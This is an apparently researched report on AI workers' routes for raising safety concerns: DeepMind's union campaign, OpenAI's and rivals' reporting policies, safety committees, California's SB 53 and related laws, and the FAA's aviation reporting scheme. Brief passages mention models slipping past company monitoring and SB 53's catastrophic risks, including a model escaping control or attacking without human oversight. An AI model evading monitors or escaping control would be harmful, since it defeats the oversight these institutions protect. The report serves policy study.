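Google seems to have had this limit in mind from the start. In May it told reporters that it had declined to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026), although the staff campaign was about something else. According to organisers who spoke to Steinhorn, the company now argues that the law confines bargaining to those subjects, which is true of compulsory bargaining.

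Even on pay, the duty is only to negotiate. Google could attend every meeting, explain its offer and refuse to improve it.

Google and the union can agree to bargain over more topics, and the union would have some means of persuading Google to do so. For instance, the union could accept a smaller pay rise in return for an ethics body. Well-paid researchers may be more willing than most workers to make that trade, though a member who joined over pay might object.

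A voluntary promise can also be hard to enforce, because British law presumes that a collective agreement is not legally binding unless it is in writing and states that it is. A new pledge on weapons might therefore be as easy to withdraw as the one Google made in 2018. An individual right to refuse work would be stronger if the agreement made it part of each employee's contract. The employee could then enforce it without the union's help, though Google could still try to renegotiate it later.

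### Protection for members

British union members have much of their legal protection even if their employer doesn't recognise the union. An employer may not dismiss or penalise someone for joining a union, taking part in its activities at an appropriate time, or campaigning for or against recognition. Workers can also bring a union official to a disciplinary or grievance hearing to put their case, though the official may not answer questions for them.

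British employees also have more general protection against dismissal than most Americans. An employer must be able to show a fair reason for dismissing anyone with two years' service, a threshold that falls to six months in January 2027. A researcher dismissed for a supposed leak could make Google explain its decision to a tribunal. She might still lose, because mishandling confidential information can be a fair reason. Even employees who win rarely get their jobs back.

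Recognition would help the union use these rights. Its representatives would get paid time off for their duties, and Google would have to give them information they needed for bargaining and consult them about large-scale redundancies. The union could also appoint safety representatives. An experienced union representative might know of comparable disciplinary cases that an employee objecting alone would not.

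No one has publicly reported Google dismissing or disciplining anyone at DeepMind for supporting the union. Most employees who speak to reporters still do so anonymously, and one told WIRED they did so because they feared backlash.

The organisers' strongest protection may be that Google needs them. According to Steinhorn, the organisers think researchers are hard to replace and say management worries about people leaving. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) gives some independent support, reporting in August that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late and that several leading researchers had joined rival companies. Some organisers want to unionise now because they expect AI to automate more of their work, which could make them easier to replace.

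### A right to refuse, and a right to strike

Granting the demand for a right to refuse work on moral grounds could make some projects hard to staff if enough people refused, although Google could still take any contract and find other people to do the work. If a military project needed ten people with a rare skill and eight of the twelve who had it refused, Google would have to hire more people, delay the project or give it up.

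It is hard to define what counts as taking part. British law has long let doctors and nurses refuse to participate in abortions. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that two Glasgow midwives could not refuse to supervise other staff, because the right covers only hands-on involvement. The line is harder to draw with a general-purpose model. An engineer who makes Gemini better at reading images might help a doctor, an advertiser and a targeting officer with the same piece of work. A right to decline only projects labelled as military would not stop the military from using her other work, while a broader right could let her refuse most of her job.

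Nolan reports that the campaign also plans "research strikes", in which employees would together stop working on core products such as the Gemini assistant. A union can call a strike without being recognised, but it must ballot the members concerned and give the employer ten days' notice, down from 14 before the 2025 Act. The dispute must also relate "wholly or mainly" to matters such as terms of employment, discipline or the allocation of work. A strike only to end the Pentagon contract would probably fail this test.

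A 1977 case about a football broadcast closely resembles the situation at DeepMind. A broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa because its members opposed apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused. DeepMind's staff want a right of refusal, which is a term of that kind.

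This may not be enough. In a 1982 case in the House of Lords, Lord Cross said that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment terms just by demanding that the employer write the union's wishes into staff contracts. A court would look for the real reason for a strike at DeepMind, and the campaign's many statements about ending military contracts would help Google's lawyers. A dispute about workload would be legally safer. In 1993 the Court of Appeal allowed teachers to boycott national curriculum tests, which many also disliked on educational grounds, because the dispute was mainly about the extra work.

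If a strike broke the rules, Google could ask a court to stop it, and strikers would lose much of their protection against dismissal. Employees who stopped work without the union's backing generally couldn't claim unfair dismissal at all. Even in a lawful dispute, someone who continued other research but refused to work on Gemini could lose some or all of their pay.

### Management and the staff who oppose the union

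Google says it values direct dialogue with its employees and that they have a right to make an informed decision about joining a union. Organisers told Steinhorn that management first argued that unions were undemocratic but had since become "timid" about opposing them.

Some staff oppose the union. Google's spokesman told WIRED that the company had listened to "both those seeking to unionize and those opposed", but the opponents have not explained their reasons publicly. They may think that armed forces in democracies should have good AI, or they may prefer to negotiate their own pay. They could also reasonably complain that a union can now win with the votes of a minority of staff and then bargain for everyone. Supporters could answer that anyone who objects is free to vote no.

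A ballot could settle whether staff want a union, but it would be a poor way to judge a safety concern. Staff might vote yes over holiday pay, or vote no because they dislike unions, even if they think a model is dangerous. A recognised union would still need a way to examine its members' warnings before taking them to management. The proposed ethics body might do this if it had technical staff and access to test results, but the published demands do not cover these details.

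### The lifelong ban on criticism

Sofia Liguori was involved in the union campaign before she resigned from DeepMind in October 2026. She had joined in 2023 to work on AI for electricity grids, and became uneasy as she learned about Google's contract with Israel. According to Biddle, she stopped working the day after Google announced its Pentagon deal, taking sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer believed their technology would benefit society overall.

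She then criticised Google's military work in a BBC interview, although her contract banned her from criticising the company for life. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that she had decided to ignore the clause. Colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar wording. Dozens joined an internal discussion, where some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*, according to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026).

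International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that Google said it did not enforce the restriction against former employees and had changed its terms for new hires. The new contracts omit the part that extended the restriction past the end of employment. Existing contracts had not changed by 5 November, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Steinhorn writes that Google is considering amending existing contracts too, but Google has not announced this and other outlets have not confirmed it.

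The staff have good reason to want the change in writing. Even if an executive's assurance is sincere, a successor may see things differently. A clause can also deter people even if nobody ever takes it to court. One employee told the Washington Post that even if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". OpenAI, by comparison, wrote to most of its former staff in 2024 to release them from their non-disparagement clauses.

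Whistleblowing law limits Google's clause, because no British contract can stop a worker from making a disclosure that the law protects, which can include a warning that someone's health or safety is in danger. But the law protects going to the press only under stricter conditions than telling the employer or a regulator, and it may not protect a moral objection to a lawful contract at all. The clause therefore poses the greatest risk to people who, like Liguori, object to what a company does openly.

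Google probably changed its new contracts because of the publicity that followed her resignation, although it has not said so. It made the change before the unions applied to the CAC. Recognition would not oblige the company to bargain over the ban on criticism in the old contracts either, because it would have to bargain only over pay, hours and holiday. But the ban is a term of employment, so a union would be on much firmer legal ground calling a strike to remove it than calling one over the Pentagon.

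## Company reporting policies, safety committees and the laws behind them

The union campaign at Google DeepMind could take many more months. In the meantime, employees worried about a model can use Google's official reporting channels. All the leading developers have such channels, and since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to accept anonymous reports. But the company decides who reads the reports and what happens next, even when the complaint is about its own decisions.

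### One report at OpenAI

The Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) revised in January contains the most detailed rules that any of these companies has made public. Suppose an OpenAI researcher discovers that the company's monitoring misses one kind of misbehaviour in a new model. The release is three weeks away, and her manager has listened to her and decided to go ahead.

Anyone who works for OpenAI, including interns and contractors, may file a report under the policy. They first have to work out whether to use the procedure for misconduct or the one for AI safety concerns. *Misconduct* mainly means breaking the law or company policy, for example by deliberately skipping a required test. An *AI safety concern* is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. An employee who thinks colleagues made a bad decision can have such a concern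 even if everyone followed the rules.

OpenAI prefers staff to discuss safety concerns in the normal course of work, because judging them takes a lot of context. Employees can also go to the Compliance team at any time, or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance runs. (OpenAI (2026) dated the line to April 2024 when it announced its revised policy, but it had earlier given senators a date of March 2024.) The line accepts anonymous reports, and Compliance can use it to send questions to employees without learning their names. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify them, but the details of a report may still do so if, for example, it concerns a test that only a few people ran.

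OpenAI aims to reply to a misconduct report within two working days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents and interviews the people involved. The reporter normally gets an update within 30 days. In some types of cases, including retaliation, Compliance may follow up 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

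The researcher's safety concern gets a lighter review. Compliance discusses it with experts on the subject to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this process "is not considered a formal investigation". Compliance can refer the matter to senior leaders or a safety committee, or conclude that the right people have already decided. It then tells her the review is over.

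In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, welcomed the new deadlines in OpenAI's policy. But these appear only in the procedure for misconduct. The policy sets no deadline for answering safety concerns and does not pause a launch during the review, so OpenAI could release a model before Compliance responds to the employee who raised a concern about it.

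The review could also find nothing wrong even if she is right about the model. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach had already told executives, who replied that the tests had to move fast. Compliance could have concluded that the right people knew the facts and had made their choice. Limiting the review this way is arguably reasonable, since a compliance officer is unlikely to judge a model better than the technical staff, and a company can't reopen every decision that someone dislikes. But the process then mostly checks who made the decision, and does little to separate sound warnings from unsound ones.

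OpenAI prohibits retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith or helps a colleague to do so. Its definition includes demotion, lost responsibilities and deliberate isolation, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". If the researcher gets a poor appraisal two months later, she and her manager may disagree about whether it is retaliation or performance management. AIWI also doubts that she could enforce the company's promises beyond what the law already requires, because US employment contracts usually preserve the employer's right to dismiss at will. The policy gives her no right to appeal the outcome.

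She can go to a government agency or to Congress without telling OpenAI. But she needs permission to take company information to a journalist or an outside safety organisation, because the policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, along with unauthorised use of alternative communication channels.

### What the other companies have published

Anthropic's reporting policy, published in December 2025, covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. According to AIWI, staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting system, and unpublished policies cover other misconduct. Under the published rules, an employee who thinks the scaling policy is too weak has no breach to report through the anonymous channel, but she could use the general forum for safety concerns that Anthropic's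 *Voluntary Commitments* describes.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published a whistleblowing policy by January 2026, according to AIWI's assessment. Most of what is known about their rules comes from *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which contains companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades them on safety. Meta did not answer. The table combines those answers with what the companies have since published.

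| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public rules | Full policy | Breaches of its scaling policy only | General code of conduct | None |
| Dangers that break no rule | Included | Included | Included | Not included |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, no specified safeguards |
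| Deadlines | For misconduct, since 2026 | No answer | Outcome within 90 days | None |
| Penalties for retaliating | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not specified |

Google DeepMind describes the best timetable and says staff may go to regulators if the company misses the deadlines, but outsiders cannot check this because they have not seen the policy. OpenAI claimed "full" protection for outside disclosures in reply to a question that mentioned journalists and civil-society groups as well as regulators, but its own note to the answer refers only to government agencies. This discrepancy makes the other answers harder to trust.

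None of the companies selected "ombudsperson" as someone who could receive a report, and none claimed to have specific remedies, such as compensation or reinstatement, for employees who suffer retaliation. Google DeepMind acknowledged that its contracts contain clauses that could limit public disclosure. A year later, its staff began comparing their lifelong bans on criticism.

A published reporting policy at least lets a worried employee read the rules without asking for them. AIWI's *AI Companies* argues that such policies contain no trade secrets, and notes that companies such as the chip-equipment maker ASML publish theirs. When AIWI asked AI developers to do the same, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

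### Committees that might stop a release

OpenAI's most powerful committee is the Safety and Security Committee. It is a committee of the board, so the directors choose its members. Under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in 2025, the committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

OpenAI's leadership appoints senior staff to the Safety Advisory Group. The group reviews evidence under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, and recommends safeguards. It can't stop a release by itself because the leadership may reject its advice. The board's committee oversees those decisions.

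Compliance may refer a concern to either body, but the researcher has no right to put it on the agenda herself. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that staff could report to a director or board committee, but the 2026 policy doesn't list directors among its reporting routes. She could still write to a director, as Aschenbrenner did in 2023, though he says he received a formal warning for it.

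Korbak and colleagues also addressed their October letter to OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council, as one of the bodies responsible for overseeing safety. The reporting policy doesn't mention the council, and it is unclear who appoints its members. Its name suggests that its role is only advisory.

Anthropic has relied more on a single executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who receives reports of breaches of the scaling policy. Under the policy's 2024 version, this officer and the chief executive together decided whether to release a model, and complaints about the officer could go to the board. In 2023 Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose their own successors and were to gain the power to elect most of the directors. The trust can influence who runs the company, but it is not involved closely enough in daily decisions to stop a particular launch.

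Senior executives at Google DeepMind have chaired a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects, and a separate council on the risks of artificial general intelligence. Management appoints both councils. Meta's 2025 safety framework left decisions about risky models to senior leaders, and xAI planned in its framework to make a particular person responsible for each risk, but neither framework gave staff a standing committee to approach.

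No leading AI developer is known to let staff choose any member of a safety committee. Executives who sit on one may understand the technology well, but the people who appointed them often want the model released. Even a powerful committee can act only on matters brought to it. Microsoft, for example, tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

### What California requires

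SB 53, the law behind California's requirement, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces the part of the state's Labor Code that contains the law's main protections for staff.

The strongest protection is for *covered employees*, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The OpenAI researcher would almost certainly qualify, but a product engineer who noticed the same flaw might not. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that most employees whose work relates to safety will probably be covered, but that a court may have to decide how far the term extends. Contractors are not covered, although developers often hire them to look for dangerous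 behaviour in models.

A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety if she has reasonable cause to believe it results from a catastrophic risk. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A flaw that might injure 40 people, or 1,000 people in 1,000 separate incidents, does not qualify.

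The researcher may have an easier option. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If OpenAI has committed in its framework to monitoring that it isn't doing, she can report a breach of the law without estimating how many people might die. California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a legal violation, so the product engineer could probably make this report too.

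Large developers must provide a way for covered employees to report these matters anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the reporter every month on the investigation and any action, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director or officer of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person. In its published policy, OpenAI does not promise the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to officers and directors, as AIWI noted in January, though the company may provide both in practice.

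A quarterly report is a good way to tell directors about a persistent problem, but it is often too slow to stop an imminent release. If the researcher files in early January, the directors may not see her report until the end of March, more than two months after the model comes out.

The law gives an employee who reported a concern the most help if she loses her job and sues. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This partly makes up for the company holding most of the evidence. A court can also issue a temporary order before the case ends, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter her colleagues from using their rights.

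The protections have gaps. An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim under this section if the company identified and punished her. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify reporters. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so the main deterrent for a rich company is a lawsuit by the employee.

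From January 2027, the state attorney general must publish a yearly summary of reports from covered employees, with identifying details removed. The summary may provide the first public count of how often AI staff use such a law.

### Other states, Congress and Europe

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires an anonymous reporting process, monthly updates and quarterly summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these as going beyond California's requirements, but Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, more accurately describes the Illinois provisions as closely tracking California's. Illinois does let covered employees use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. Connecticut has also copied the California model. Its ban on retaliation took effect in October 2026,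 and developers there must have anonymous channels by January 2027.

New York's RAISE Act, which also takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower provisions. A researcher in New York may still be better protected than one in California. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if only one person is at risk and nobody has broken a law.

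The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply a similar test nationwide and also cover dangers to national security. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Senators Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress normally has to pass. Their version covers contractors. The proposals would also stop employers from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration. Congress had not enacted them by August. According to The Information, several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have opposed whistleblower protection bills, arguing that trade secrets might get out.

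Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Staff can report a failure to do this as a breach, and no threshold of 50 casualties applies. In November 2025 the European AI Office opened an online tool that accepts anonymous reports from people who work with a developer and lets officials reply to them. A researcher in San Francisco could use it to report a model sold in Europe, but might find it hard to enforce European employment protections against an American employer.

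Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects some disclosures to the press. OpenAI's appendix for EU staff lists the circumstances, which include an imminent danger to the public and a failure by the company or the authorities to act in time on an earlier report.

### Five people with the same concern

If four colleagues agree with the OpenAI researcher, the reporting laws do little to help the five of them act as a group. Each could file a report but would have to qualify individually, and California's law would not cover a contractor.

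The five could also sign one report, but gathering the signatures is harder. SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Most colleagues are none of these. The researcher might therefore be protected when she sends a report to her manager, but not when she shows the draft to a peer and asks him to sign.

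US labour law has almost the opposite limitation, since it protects staff who recruit colleagues, but usually not when their concern is a danger to the public. The five would be safest sending management a letter that could qualify under both laws, such as one about a breach of the safety framework and the understaffing that caused it.

OpenAI forbids retaliation against staff who assist a colleague, and the EU directive protects "facilitators", who help someone to report in confidence. These rules would protect a colleague who checked the researcher's figures, but they don't help the researcher find out who else is worried.

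Quarterly reports to directors could have a modest collective effect. If five people reported the same flaw separately, a director would have a chance to notice the pattern. None of the state laws or published company policies requires the company to combine such reports, or to tell any of the five that others have come forward. (Outside services that match confidential reports try to fill this gap.)

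### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. OpenAI's four assessors, which include METR, each work within an agreed scope.

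The White House has encouraged this kind of arrangement. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, reports that OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in late September that includes a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord's commitments "morally binding", which presumably means they can't be enforced in court.

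An on-site evaluator could be very useful for a worried researcher to talk to. METR's staff understand the technology, don't depend on OpenAI for promotion and can publish what they find. They may also hear the same worry from several people, as an ombudsperson would. But neither company appears to have made its evaluators a route for staff complaints, and evaluators are not among the outside authorities to which OpenAI's policy lets staff report freely.

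An OpenAI researcher can presumably answer METR's questions within the agreed scope, but if she volunteers something outside it, she may be disclosing confidential information to a third party. The October dismissals, which OpenAI attributes to mishandling of sensitive information, make this a serious worry. According to Koch, Balesni says he was told the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

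The evaluators have little legal protection. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 does not shield them from retaliation if they report a danger or help a government investigation. However, Anthropic's policy on breaches of its scaling rules seems to let evaluation organisations use its anonymous channel, according to AIWI. A company that wanted staff to talk to its evaluators could solve much of the problem with a written rule that any employee may discuss any safety concern with them in confidence. The evaluators would then need an agreed way to raise those concerns without revealing who had spoken.

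### Whether to use the official channel

A company's official channel can be much faster than the alternatives. A manager who learns of a failed test in the morning can postpone a launch that afternoon, while a regulator might need weeks to understand the problem. People inside the company can also examine the model, the test records and the proposed fix, which outsiders normally don't have. If the concern turns out to be mistaken, a private review lets the employee drop it without a public dispute or the disclosure of company secrets.

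In support of such channels, AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. The study found that companies with more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The channels may have helped managers fix problems early, or well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

The main objection is that the company judges complaints against itself. This matters a great deal when the complaint is about a launch that senior management has approved, but less when it is about a colleague's false expense claims, which management usually wants to know about. Company lawyers have a duty to protect the company, not the person reporting. AIWI warns that OpenAI's policy doesn't rule out using legal privilege to keep discussions of a report out of a later retaliation case. OpenAI gave its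 Compliance team a larger role in 2026, which should reduce the lawyers' influence, but it doesn't explain in the policy how independent that team is.

AIWI also cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure doesn't show this by itself, because most people report internally first. Suppose 950 employees report inside their companies and 50 go outside, and employers punish 20 percent of each group. Internal reporters would account for 190 of the 200 retaliation cases, or 95 percent, even though both groups faced the same risk.

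Staff who report a concern only internally may lack legal protection, because some laws cover only people who report outside the company. The US Supreme Court has held that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, do not cover someone who reported to their employer but not to the Securities and Exchange Commission. California's SB 53 also covers internal reports, but employees in other states may not have equivalent protection. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious. This is sensible advice, but it reduces the speed that makes internal channels attractive.

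None of the major AI companies publishes how many reports it receives, how many lead to a change, or how many of the staff who made them later leave. These figures would help to show how well the channels work. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 percent published some statistics on whistleblowing cases, so such figures are not too sensitive to release.

### How far staff know and trust the channels

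There is no good survey yet of how often staff at AI developers keep quiet about safety concerns. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82 percent of AI workers had kept quiet in a meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent mentioned fear of losing equity. These reasons are plausible, but the survey comes from a commercial agency and covers worries about accuracy as well as danger, and silence in meetings rather than in reporting channels, so it is weak evidence about staff at the leading developers.

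AIWI and Coventry University have designed a more relevant survey. It asks staff at six leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, what channels they have for raising concerns and what stops them from speaking up. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which should encourage honesty but will make it harder to compare the companies' channels.

The best evidence for now comes from AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders. A large share did not know about their company's internal reporting system or did not understand it. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or would be a trap. AIWI doesn't give numbers, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity are probably more worried than their colleagues. One former insider said that managers automatically found out when an employee took the training on how to report a concern, which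 a company could easily fix.

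## Aviation safety reporting run jointly by airlines, unions and the regulator

AI developers choose who reviews their employees' reports, but pilots at most large US airlines can report safety concerns to a committee on which their union and the government each have a seat. This scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), began as a trial at American Airlines in 1994. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, first issued general guidance on it in January 1997, according to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*.

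To start a programme, an airline signs a memorandum of understanding with the FAA and usually with the union for the staff concerned. The FAA's *About ASAP* lists the union as optional, since some operators have none. Pilots, mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew often have separate programmes. Each programme has an event review committee of a manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector.

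### One pilot's report

Suppose air traffic control clears a pilot to climb to 10,000 feet. She enters the wrong altitude, reaches 10,400 and comes back down, and nobody outside the cockpit notices. She has broken a federal rule, and the FAA can suspend her licence, so she has good reason to keep quiet. But if other crews are making the same mistake, the airline needs to know.

Under the FAA's current guidance, *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), an employee sends a report to the airline's ASAP manager, who passes it to the three committee members, with the employee's name removed if the members prefer. Since 2018 the law has presumed that such a report is valid, but the committee can still exclude it.

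The committee must exclude a report if the employee who filed it knowingly broke a rule or showed gross disregard for safety, although it can make an exception for a pilot dealing with an emergency. It also excludes reports of actions outside the employee's job, and reports that appear to involve crime, alcohol, controlled substances, other substance abuse or deliberate falsification. If the employee has reported the same mistake before and the committee has already dealt with its cause, the members can agree to exclude the new report.

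The members decide by consensus, which means each must find the result acceptable but need not prefer it. If they can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept the report. According to the guidance, a programme will fail if the airline, the union or the FAA overrules its own representative.

Here the committee would probably accept the report and might ask her to do extra training. Once she completes it, the FAA takes no action against her, and the training should not appear in her personnel file. If she refuses, the committee excludes the report and her case goes back to the FAA.

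The airline may not use her report to discipline her. But if it learned of the climb independently, for example from air traffic control, it can discipline her on that evidence. Pilots and airlines have fought hard over this exception.

If the committee excludes her report, how much protection she loses depends on the reason. If she had been drinking, the FAA and the airline could use everything she wrote, and the FAA could pass it to the police. If she had deliberately ignored the altitude limit, the FAA could use the date, flight number and nature of the violation to start its own investigation, but could not use her written account as evidence.

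Her co-pilot may also have broken a rule. If he hasn't filed a report, the committee can invite him to submit one and receive the same protection. If he declines, the committee refers his part in the event to the FAA. Without that invitation, a pilot's honest report could expose a colleague who had no chance to file one.

The committee might also find that a confusing cockpit procedure caused the mistake. It can recommend a change, but it can't rewrite the procedure or ground an aircraft. If the airline declines the recommendation, its reason goes into the programme's database, where the union and the FAA can see it.

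### How many reports, and how much they reveal

By January 2011, 62 of the 94 US airlines flying under the main rules for scheduled and large charter carriers had at least one Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), according to the FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011). Among those without one, the most common explanation was that the company was too small or lacked resources. Disagreements with a union were the explanation in four responses.

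The FAA now counts 262 operators and 767 programmes (*Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs*). Many of these operators are not airlines. The FAA's *Active ASAP Participants* (2023) lists the flight departments of the Mayo Clinic, Madison Square Garden and a motor-racing team.

Pilots at large airlines use the system often. Delta's pilots filed more than 25,000 reports in 2025, or nearly 70 a day, according to the airline's *Safety in Flight*. They would probably file far fewer if they thought reporting endangered their careers, so most of those who file presumably regard it as routine.

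In the best recent data, which come from business aviation, most reports covered events that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Members of the Air Charter Safety Foundation (2026) filed 760 reports between January and June 2026, and 703 of them (92.5 percent) were the only source of information about the event. Several people can report the same event, so this is a share of reports rather than events. The most common subject was a wrong altitude, which an operator would want to know about even though most such errors cause no harm.

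The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, and others gave a higher estimate. They said about 98 percent of the information from voluntary programmes would disappear if the people supplying it faced prosecution and penalties, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009). It is unclear how they reached this figure, and the foundation was campaigning for stronger legal protection at the time.

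### What the auditors found

In January 2006, a contract mechanic at El Paso airport died while checking a running engine for an oil leak. The two pilots running the engine filed an ASAP report within 24 hours, and the committee accepted it. An FAA inspector who believed that someone had intentionally disregarded safety complained to the transport department's inspector general, an internal watchdog.

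DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) reports that the FAA's member of the committee had once been a pilot for the same airline and later gave the airline and union members a copy of the inspector's confidential complaint. He also did not see the pilots' report until the committee meeting, seven days after the accident, although the other two members had received it immediately. A government seat on a committee is much less useful if the person in it is close to the company or gets the evidence late.

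The auditors wanted the FAA to exclude accidents, because investigators already know about them and an ASAP report would add little. The FAA disagreed, arguing that pilots might be more candid with a committee they trusted than with federal investigators. Its 2020 guidance still doesn't list accidents among the exclusions.

The auditors also worried that people saw ASAP as an amnesty. In the FAA's own reviews, 50 percent of respondents said so in 2005, 16 percent in 2006 and 25 percent in 2007. These percentages are not very reliable, since the 2006 review had only 12 participants. But some pilots objected even to a committee asking for more information about an event, and without that information it would be hard to tell a careless report from an important one.

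The more serious criticism was that the FAA did little with the reports it received. Staff at one airline filed 310 reports in a quarter, and the FAA's summary listed three safety improvements and omitted the subjects of the remaining reports. At another airline, concerns about crews missing checklist items came up three quarters in a row. The FAA had no way to find out whether a problem at one airline was also occurring at others.

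In 2009, 13 large airlines were already taking part in a shared system for analysing such data, but the system could not search for new trends. In 2013 the FAA still did not let its inspectors use the system's confidential data to oversee airlines. This restriction made the system less useful, but it was sensible because airlines and staff might have stopped contributing if their reports had led to inspections.

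The FAA had a similar problem with its own staff. It had promised not to punish air traffic controllers for mistakes they reported, but a 2012 audit found that it was collecting plenty of data without using it effectively to improve safety, according to Claims Journal's *Federal Air Safety Program Falling Short* (2012).

### Four airlines lose their programmes

Until the FAA changed its rules, each ASAP agreement came up for renewal every two years, and the airline, the union and the FAA all had to agree to renew it. The parties failed to agree at four airlines. Delta's pilots left the programme in December 2006, and the pilot programmes at American, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008.

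All four disputes concerned what an airline could do to a pilot who had reported a mistake. According to the inspector general, Delta's union objected when the airline interviewed pilots who had filed reports or gave them extra flying tests. Managers saw the interviews and tests as ways to correct errors, while many pilots saw them as punishment.

At American, the union and management disagreed about discipline based on evidence the airline had obtained independently. The union wanted to limit such discipline and said the company was using the programme to punish captains for inadvertent mistakes, according to NBC DFW. Management wanted to keep its power to discipline pilots it thought did not deserve protection. The FAA extended the agreement during the talks, but the two sides failed to agree.

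Relations at American were already bad. Its unions had accepted pay cuts after the attacks of September 2001 and then learned of executive bonuses, according to AeroSafety World (2008). The pilots' union told its members that the programme had ended because management had "lost the trust of its pilots". The magazine's editor knew someone at American who blamed both sides.

There is no public count of the safety reports American's pilots made before, during and after the lapse. In January 2009, with the pilots' programme still suspended, American opened a new ASAP for more than 18,000 flight attendants, which it called the largest in the world. This suggests that the trouble lay in the relationship between the airline and its pilots, since the company was willing to run such a programme and another group of its employees was willing to join.

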